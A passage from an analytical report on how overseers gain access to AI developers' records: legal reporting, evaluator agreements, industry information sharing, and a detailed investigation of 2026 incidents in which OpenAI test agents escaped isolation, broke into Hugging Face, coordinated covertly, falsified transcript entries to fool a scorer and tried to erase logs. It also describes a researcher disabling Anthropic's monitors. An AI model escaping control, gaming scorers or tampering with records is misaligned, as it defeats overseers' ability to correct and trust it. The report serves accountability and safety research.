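From 2027 the office must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The text does not expressly require the office to publish this report. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Since the definition is so narrow, the number of qualifying incidents reviewed may well be zero in some years, even if agents escaped many times.

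### Whether data provided by law are too coarse for audits

Simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues only partly support the view that anonymised or aggregated data obtained under access laws are usually too coarse for an audit. Totals for large groups stayed reliable, and most of the errors came from cut-down individual records. When the researchers removed 70% of the individual records, the share of estimates within the range given by the full data fell from 100% to 68% on average.

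Auditors who could not query the model at all had to rebuild it from some of the data, which left less for the audit. In the parole case, they would have needed about 160% more data for at least 90% of their estimates to fall within that range. These results concern fairness in relatively simple prediction models. They come from public datasets that the researchers themselves reduced, so they don't show how often companies or governments provide inadequate data under access laws.

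Public records requests and court orders have produced detailed records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain data on individuals, including predictions from COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Researchers used court orders to get similar data for a 2021 audit of a risk assessment tool at the US immigration enforcement agency. Even detailed data can be incomplete. Zaccour and colleagues cite a suggestion that ProPublica's data lacked some of the information COMPAS used, which may have affected the results.

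They also observe that, without legal standards, the organisation under audit mostly sets the terms of access. A law can improve this by naming the fields an auditor must receive and limiting the holder's right to remove them. The EU's Digital Services Act has a useful rule of this kind, which requires online platforms to anonymise or pseudonymise personal data (replace names with codes) unless doing so would make the research impossible.

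California's yearly report will probably be too coarse for most safety queries, though totals are sometimes adequate. It may cover only a handful of incidents, and the law does not require it to include the number of agent runs. If it also omits the developer, model and date, a hospital could not use it to find out whether an intrusion in its own logs was one of the reported incidents.

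## Access by agreement: evaluators, embedded staff and industry exchanges

Outsiders with no legal right to a developer's records have to negotiate for access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant it through individually drafted contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but, as the paper points out, does not specify what that means in practice.

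### The terms of an access agreement

An access agreement has to settle at least nine things, and a bad clause on any of them can prevent an evaluator from answering a safety query.

| Term | What the parties settle | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which questions the evaluator may investigate | The evaluator notices something alarming and may not follow it up |
| Records | Which logs, transcripts and documents it may read | The set leaves out the week of the incident |
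| Place and tools | Whose offices, computers and software it uses | It can open transcripts one at a time but not search them |
| Queries to models | Which versions it may test, and with which safeguards | It gets the released version, but an internal one caused the incident |
| Publication | Who decides what the report contains and when it appears | The report appears after the model's release |
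| Redaction | What the developer may remove, and whether readers learn of it | Readers get the conclusion without the evidence |
| Payment | Who pays for staff and computing | An evaluator that needs the next contract softens its findings |
| Conflicts of interest | Which other business or personal ties are acceptable | The evaluator also earns money from selling the developer's products |
| Duties after the work ends | Secrecy, deletion of records, limits on working for rivals | The evaluator may not compare one company's records with another's |

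An evaluator investigating an incident needs both the records and the right to query the model. New tests cannot replace the records, but they can show whether the model would do the same again, provided the evaluator can query the version involved.

An agreement that is otherwise generous can still give evaluators too little time. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they disclose the conditions they worked in. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes one such disclosure by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five for its Astra model, but SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment.

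An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because it may lose the access it needs for its next report if it offends a developer. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR has acknowledged, in a disclosure that NPR quotes, that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

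### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

Developers also make agreements with each other. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

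- vulnerabilities, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including details of suspected attackers and their methods
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help develop biological weapons, attack computer systems or act autonomously

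Only member companies receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, a member that learns of a dangerous capability in a rival's model may use the information to improve its own tests, but not to plan its products.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve legitimate research or an attack. The forum credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements at member companies but gives no figures, so outsiders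 cannot judge how much each member contributes.

For these purposes, incomplete contributions do little harm. If a company shares one jailbreak and withholds ten, the other members can still block the one it shared. But an overseer could not use the exchange to count incidents or show that something did not happen, because no member has to share everything it knows.

In 2026 members reportedly also began to share information about rivals that copy their models. A rival can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. The rival can spread its questions over many accounts and several developers, so detecting distillation may require linking accounts in the same way as detecting misuse. The companies have a stronger motive to cooperate on this than on most safety matters, because each is also protecting its own product.

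### Competition law and voluntary membership

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. In the United States and the EU, an exchange of prices, customer lists or business plans can be illegal if it helps competitors coordinate instead of competing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum spent about a year with their lawyers defining what they could share. The forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it does not explain the rules in detail.

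The antitrust risk depends heavily on the kind of record. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. The text of a jailbreak or an attacker's network address fits that description well, but usage figures by industry, customer names and release dates do not. Sharing information about those who copy models falls in between, because it concerns a real abuse but also helps established companies against new competitors.

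The legal risk also depends on what companies do with the information. Three developers who learn that a customer is dangerous are on fairly safe ground if each decides separately to close the customer's account, but they may be accused of a boycott if they agree not to serve the customer. The most awkward case for competition law is a customer who stays below every developer's alarm level, because developers would have to find such customers by comparing records that also show who buys from whom. An intermediary or a private comparison of lists could keep most names hidden, and a law could expressly permit the exchange.

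Because the exchange is voluntary, members can also hold back information that embarrasses them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, so taking part in an exchange should not trigger a duty to report to a regulator. This makes sense for near misses and early warnings, but it could mean that six companies know about a serious incident that no regulator has heard of. A better rule would be that sharing creates no new duty to report, but companies must still meet any reporting duties they already have.

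The exchange also leaves out most other parties that hold part of the record, including victims, outside evaluators and non-member developers. It does include some hosts, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are major hosts as well as developers. The Frontier Model Forum plans to start by admitting other frontier AI companies on a trial basis, and may later open channels to governments.

### One evaluator and four companies

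For its first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, METR, an outside body, collected information from four competitors. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, lists them as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR got technical access to their models and reviewed non-public information about the models' capabilities, their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and the measures for controlling them. It also wrote a private report on each company. The companies could therefore take part without seeing each other's records, which avoids much of the competition problem.

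METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the access covered the most capable internal models and information about how the companies used them. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

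METR could reach this second conclusion without a complete log of every agent's actions. It argued from the agents' capabilities, using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about the companies' monitoring. One of its researchers also worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and tried to defeat the company's monitors, acting in place of an AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, these would have revealed the plan almost immediately. METR inferred that current models, which have to reason in readable text to solve hard problems, would find the monitors very hard to beat.

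Such a conclusion becomes outdated as models improve. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so it recommends assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of examining each model once, at release.

The evidence about past incidents is weaker. METR combined public reports, incidents that companies had disclosed to it privately, and cases of cheating in its own tests. A company that monitors well and discloses openly will report more incidents than one that looks less carefully, so incident counts are a poor guide to which company is safest. The collection is good evidence that agents sometimes deceive their users or exceed their instructions to finish hard tasks. METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power, but that finding depends much more than the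 first on how thoroughly the companies had searched and how much they disclosed.

Publishing findings about several companies together also limits what readers can learn about each one. METR found that the monitoring systems varied in quality, but its summary does not identify the companies with the worst ones. A customer choosing between the companies, or a regulator deciding which to inspect first, would need the private reports.

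### Embedded evaluators and the dispute over publication

After the break-ins of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" within days, and his company endorsed the evaluators' "editorial independence".

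Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. NPR adds that Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to other businesses and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. The conflict is serious because a damaging report by Faculty could reduce Accenture's sales. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter that sets minimum conditions for such work and opposes other significant business between embedded evaluators and the developers they assess.

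In October Reuters reported problems with fulfilling the promises. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both developers were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters also saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in technology contracts, but here the confidential information may be evidence that a model is dangerous.

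The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

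The developers also worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure would help protect trade secrets, but an evaluator working at two companies could notice that agents at both had used the same method of escape, even if the companies shared no records. A compromise would be to keep the embedded teams separate and let each pass agreed descriptions of incidents to a small group that compares them.

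### What Anthropic and METR agreed

Anthropic reached an access agreement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly challenge these redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

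METR can study how agents behave when Anthropic's own staff use them, but it cannot read what customers' agents did, because customer data is excluded. To learn about customers' agents, it would have to rely on summaries or some form of private computation.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The third tier, which so far contains METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio started in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The tiers give a developer time to learn whether it can trust an evaluator, but they also let it reward evaluators whose early reports it likes. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic,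 2026) says that evaluators should not hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator hoping for promotion to a higher tier still depends on the company to grant it.

On 5 November METR published its first report under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used the redaction clause to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

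The agreement did let METR warn readers about redactions. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and METR had the right to disclose whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. This is much better than silent redaction, which readers would have no reason to suspect, but it does not let them check the reasoning. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Another evaluator with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

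### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the organisations can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training). Each organisation's access depends on its task.

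| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls, and whether monitors would notice | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
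| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

These embedded engagements are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication.

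The rules on talking to staff are stricter than the phrase "employee-like access" suggests. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If other employees approach Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

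A confirmation rule guards against mistakes and rumours from employees, but prior approval makes it hard to learn about records that appear on no official list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would help show whether the records are complete, because employees may discuss failures there that nobody recorded in an incident report.

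OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Critics still see a retreat from Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both the members of the research teams and the staff those teams may interview. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said that the structure makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden.

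This criticism is fair when the pilots are compared with what was promised. They still improve on earlier practice, since they let outsiders examine training records and unreleased models over weeks or months. Apollo's right to describe the restrictions it worked under is especially valuable because it lets readers work out which conclusions the evidence cannot support.

### How far one kind of access can replace another

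Negotiations of this kind would be easier if the parties knew what each concession was worth. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated three kinds of audit and varied three resources in each: access (how much of the model's internal calculation the auditor could see), data (the number of queries or transcripts) and compute (the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network that learns to carry out the audit). They ran each combination of resources 64 times.

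The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models and let the probe see between four and 100 queries at a time. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor can already see.

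In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured how well the probe separated manipulated responses from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries the auditor made. Access to the model's raw numerical score added 0.08 on average. The auditor could also be given the model's hidden layers, which are stages of intermediate calculation. The layer closest to the output added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one closest to the input another 0.05. With all of this access, the probe's average score was about 0.69, so even full access did not make detection reliable under typical conditions.

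The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The average scores show that access and data can partly replace each other.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to 100 transcripts and one hidden layer did slightly better than an auditor with 30 times as many transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added at most 0.01 to the score. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, even with 3,000 transcripts.

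These results suggest how an evaluator might negotiate access. If a developer refuses to reveal any hidden layers, the evaluator can ask for thousands of transcripts instead and lose little accuracy in this task. If the developer offers one layer, the evaluator need not press for the rest. More computing power would be a poor substitute for access in lie detection but a better one in measuring fairness. Zaccour and colleagues found a comparable tradeoff in their simulated audits, where auditors who could not query the model needed much more data.

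Such trades stop working in the second task. When the auditor doubts that the answers are genuine, more answers from the same source do not help. As with logs that a developer may have altered, the auditor needs a different kind of evidence, in this case internal calculations that are harder to fake.

Evaluators should not treat the numbers as fixed, because how much access to hidden layers helped differed between language models. With only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a requirement based on one could be wrong for another. The researchers could measure these trade-offs only because they had full access to every model, which an evaluator negotiating for access lacks. Their charts also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor would not know which run that was.

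The transcripts came from a public collection that labels each reply as honest or a lie. An evaluator at a developer would have to determine for itself which replies were lies. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 with full access and maximum data, and more data often made the score worse. The study supports the principle that resources can partly replace each other, but it does not show how much access an evaluator needs to catch an unfamiliar form of deception in a new model. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to deployment logs and internal documents, which would be more useful for agreements about records.

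### Secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues cite work showing that people can use even ordinary customer access to infer details of a model, extract its training data or train a copy of it. An embedded evaluator sees far more than a customer, and each additional person with access to sensitive systems is another target for thieves. Anthropic also cites the need to protect information about its computing power and training methods, which rivals would want.

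These concerns are better reasons for limiting what evaluators publish or take away than for limiting what they read. An evaluator who works in the developer's offices, on its computers, can examine a transcript without being able to copy it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of a team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose that the public get a summary while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report. If a regulator had received the full version of METR's November report, it could have checked the redacted evidence on the public's behalf.

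The strength of a developer's case for redaction also depends on the subject. An assessment of how AI speeds up research is bound to touch on research methods, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. But an incident investigation mostly concerns what an agent did, what it was allowed to do and when staff noticed. Details that would help attackers usually become less dangerous once the developer has fixed the flaw, so the developer can often delay disclosing them instead of redacting them permanently.

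Evaluators have little power to insist on such distinctions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal requirements would change this. Shared minimum terms could help in the meantime, but a developer can choose another evaluator if one refuses its conditions. The terms would work only if most evaluators with the necessary skills kept to them and readers gave less weight to reports from evaluators that did not.

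## Combining records after the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Each company had part of the evidence, but they did not realize until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine some of its records. Their report describes in unusual detail what they could see and how they checked for gaps.

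### How the two companies connected their cases

Hugging Face, the victim, used its logs to reconstruct about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming a source. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's post blamed an autonomous AI agent and dated the attack only to "earlier this week". OpenAI's transcripts later showed that about 700 agents had taken part and that the main attack had begun on Saturday 11 July.

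OpenAI had the records of what its agents did, but different people in the company knew about different pieces. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that in late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using one of the message boards that agents had improvised on a server that supplied them with software packages. On 27 June a security alert led on-call staff to the same kind of activity, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server failed from heavy use, responders found signs that an intruder had administrator control of it. They took it offline, and testing resumed on 7 July.

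Linking records is usually a problem between companies, but in this case it was also a problem within OpenAI. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July or realise how significant the agents' communication was. Anyone who had seen the three reports together could have noticed that agents kept misusing the same server. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

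On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. Two days later, an alert notified OpenAI of strange activity in its research systems. This activity came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's infrastructure, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

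While investigating that alert on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in a third party's online account. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face also recognised the storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server from its own investigation.

The shared credentials were limited evidence of a link, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI accordingly says this match made it "possible" that the two incidents were the same. An unrelated attacker is much less likely to have also used the same storage account and left traces of OpenAI's server. The companies made this connection without a common format or intermediary, but it depended on OpenAI having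 saved the files and Hugging Face being willing to say which credentials it had replaced.

Combining the records also corrected the explanation of the attack. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, said the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, ExploitGym, in which a model must break into programs through specified flaws. The agents' reasoning text later suggested that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked, which Hugging Face could not have learned from its server logs. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. OpenAI had apparently not set up such a check.

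### What the investigators could examine

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions:

- which models were involved
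- what instructions the agents had
- what they did and in what order
- how their reasoning developed
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the nature of the test contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI added the last question. It also set the period as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says a model first gained administrator control of the package server on 26 June, and the last significant attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. These dates excluded the message boards of May and the attack that set off the alert on 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of the company's response.

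The evidence covered a shorter period than the agreement did. Nearly all of it dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They could ask for records but could not search the company's systems themselves. They could not query the unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that ran most or all of the other agents.

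The investigators had the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Readers learned less about redactions from a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring during the same weeks, because its evaluators could not independently disclose them, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

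### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators wrote a draft after each visit, and their understanding changed as OpenAI supplied more records.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | A minority of the activity related to the attack |
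| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Nearly all the activity on the main message board |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Put together, they amounted to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to trace an attack quickly, but it tends to find what investigators already know to look for and can miss an agent that organised others or did preparatory work.

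To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and searched their own transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team matched only three of those to an agent. A more detailed search by OpenAI matched six. With a sample of only 15, three matches are consistent with a true match rate anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

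OpenAI then repeated the check with 2,000 messages. Roughly 300 were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of those to the 285 transcripts. Allowing for authors that the search missed, it estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the agent activity.

The investigators asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set because assembling everything would take much longer. The investigators agreed, on condition that they could describe the gaps clearly. In their draft of 7 August, they warned that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI then offered a fuller set and invited them back. Their right to describe the gaps may have helped complete the evidence as much as any promise of access, although OpenAI was also still collecting records for its own investigation.

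The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It consisted of every ExploitGym transcript from the two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the board's address and the prefix agents used for their messages. A simple rule like this leaves the holder little room to decide what is relevant and lets an outsider understand what the rule may have left out.

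With the larger set of records, the investigators could see who had written and read almost any message. Before, they had been unsure whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent, and they had mistaken "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project. It was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators could also follow large joint projects from one agent to the next, and they discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier check for deception had missed.

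### Checking for missing activity

On the third visit, the investigators repeated the check with 100 randomly chosen messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out files. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the exact action that had produced each message.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Did not find the agent | 1 |

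Since 99 of the 100 messages came from agents in the dataset, Wijk and colleagues conclude that these agents wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. They estimate that the transcripts capture less of the message board activity, a bit over 90%, because many transcripts lack some of the agent's actions. Some end early, and others have gaps where the agent's container (its isolated working environment) was reset to an earlier state, which also erased the agent's memory of what it had just done. In two cases, an agent's reasoning showed that it had found messages from itself that it did not remember sending.

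These estimates are good but not exact. With a sample of 100, a result of 99 is consistent with a true share between about 94.5% and almost 100%, so "well over 95%" is a slightly stronger claim than the sample alone supports. A result of 93 is consistent with a true share between 86% and 97%. Using another method, the investigators estimated that resets had erased about 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, which fits the sample. That method first gave 7.5%, and OpenAI redacted the reasons for thinking this was too high, so readers cannot check the correction.

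A larger limitation is that the check drew its sample from the main message board, so it could not include an agent that attacked Hugging Face without writing there. The investigators did find agents communicating elsewhere, including through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on the package server, and the investigators' own searches suggested that little relevant communication took place elsewhere. But those searches covered transcripts that OpenAI had mostly selected because they mentioned the board.

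OpenAI also supplied both the messages and the transcripts. For a more independent test, investigators could randomly choose 100 of the 17,600 actions recorded in Hugging Face's logs and look for each in OpenAI's transcripts. If they could match only 80, either OpenAI's set would lack some of the attackers or the two companies' records would be hard to link, and the investigators would need to find out which.

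The investigators also cannot be certain that the message board was intact. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had enough control of the underlying system to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think significant changes are unlikely, because they saw agents try to alter messages but never succeed, and agents had little reason to alter them. However, they did not have the transcripts from the days when altering messages would have been easiest. If OpenAI had given an outsider a fingerprint of the board each day, the investigators could have checked directly for changes to earlier messages.

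### Missing times and falsified entries

The transcripts gave approximate times for the beginning and end of each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example from a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw the time t₁, then t₂ after n further steps, they placed step k at

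t₁ + (k/n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose an agent saw a clock time of 14:00 and then, 40 steps later, 14:20. The formula places the tenth step at 14:05. But if the first step took 15 minutes, the tenth cannot have happened before 14:15.

To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from those around it. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied correct times for 20 actions, and the estimates were close. But known times tend to cluster, so the main test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. One agent seemed to have tampered with its transcript before the message board existed, which the investigators suspect is an error. The times are accurate enough to show the course of the attack over several days, but often not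 to show which of two agents acted first.

Falsified entries are a more serious threat to the record. At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained a false account of a tool call. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests by agents trying to deceive the scorer. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that founded the board.

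The agents did not seem to falsify their reasoning text. They often wrote in it that a test had worked, which helped expose the test. An agent that had also disguised its reasoning would have been much harder to catch. Agents also tried to erase earlier parts of their transcripts. The investigators found no successful attempt up to 13 July, but they cannot rule one out, particularly after that date, when agents gained much more control over OpenAI's systems.

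### Using AI to read the transcripts

The three investigators could not have read all the transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI provided for free. The agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then checked selected passages by hand.

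The analysis was often poor. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked another agent to review the case, and it replied that the first agent may have made the behaviour sound too alarming.

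GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed a lie. Using another developer's model for part of the work would have reduced the risk of undetected lies, but not the risk of ordinary mistakes.

These weaknesses affect findings that a behavior was rare or absent more than findings that it occurred. If an AI flags a passage where an agent discusses how to fool the scorer, a person can read it and confirm the finding, but confirming that agents hardly ever planned to hide from humans would require reading everything the AI did not flag. The investigators therefore say they could have missed stronger examples of such planning. The same caution applies to the search for agents that tried to warn a human, which found between three and six that briefly considered doing so and none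 that did.

### Objections to the terms

Critics mainly object to what OpenAI left out. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the investigation covered only a small part of events, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure is probably a better guide to how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. His criticism has some credibility because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the investigators.

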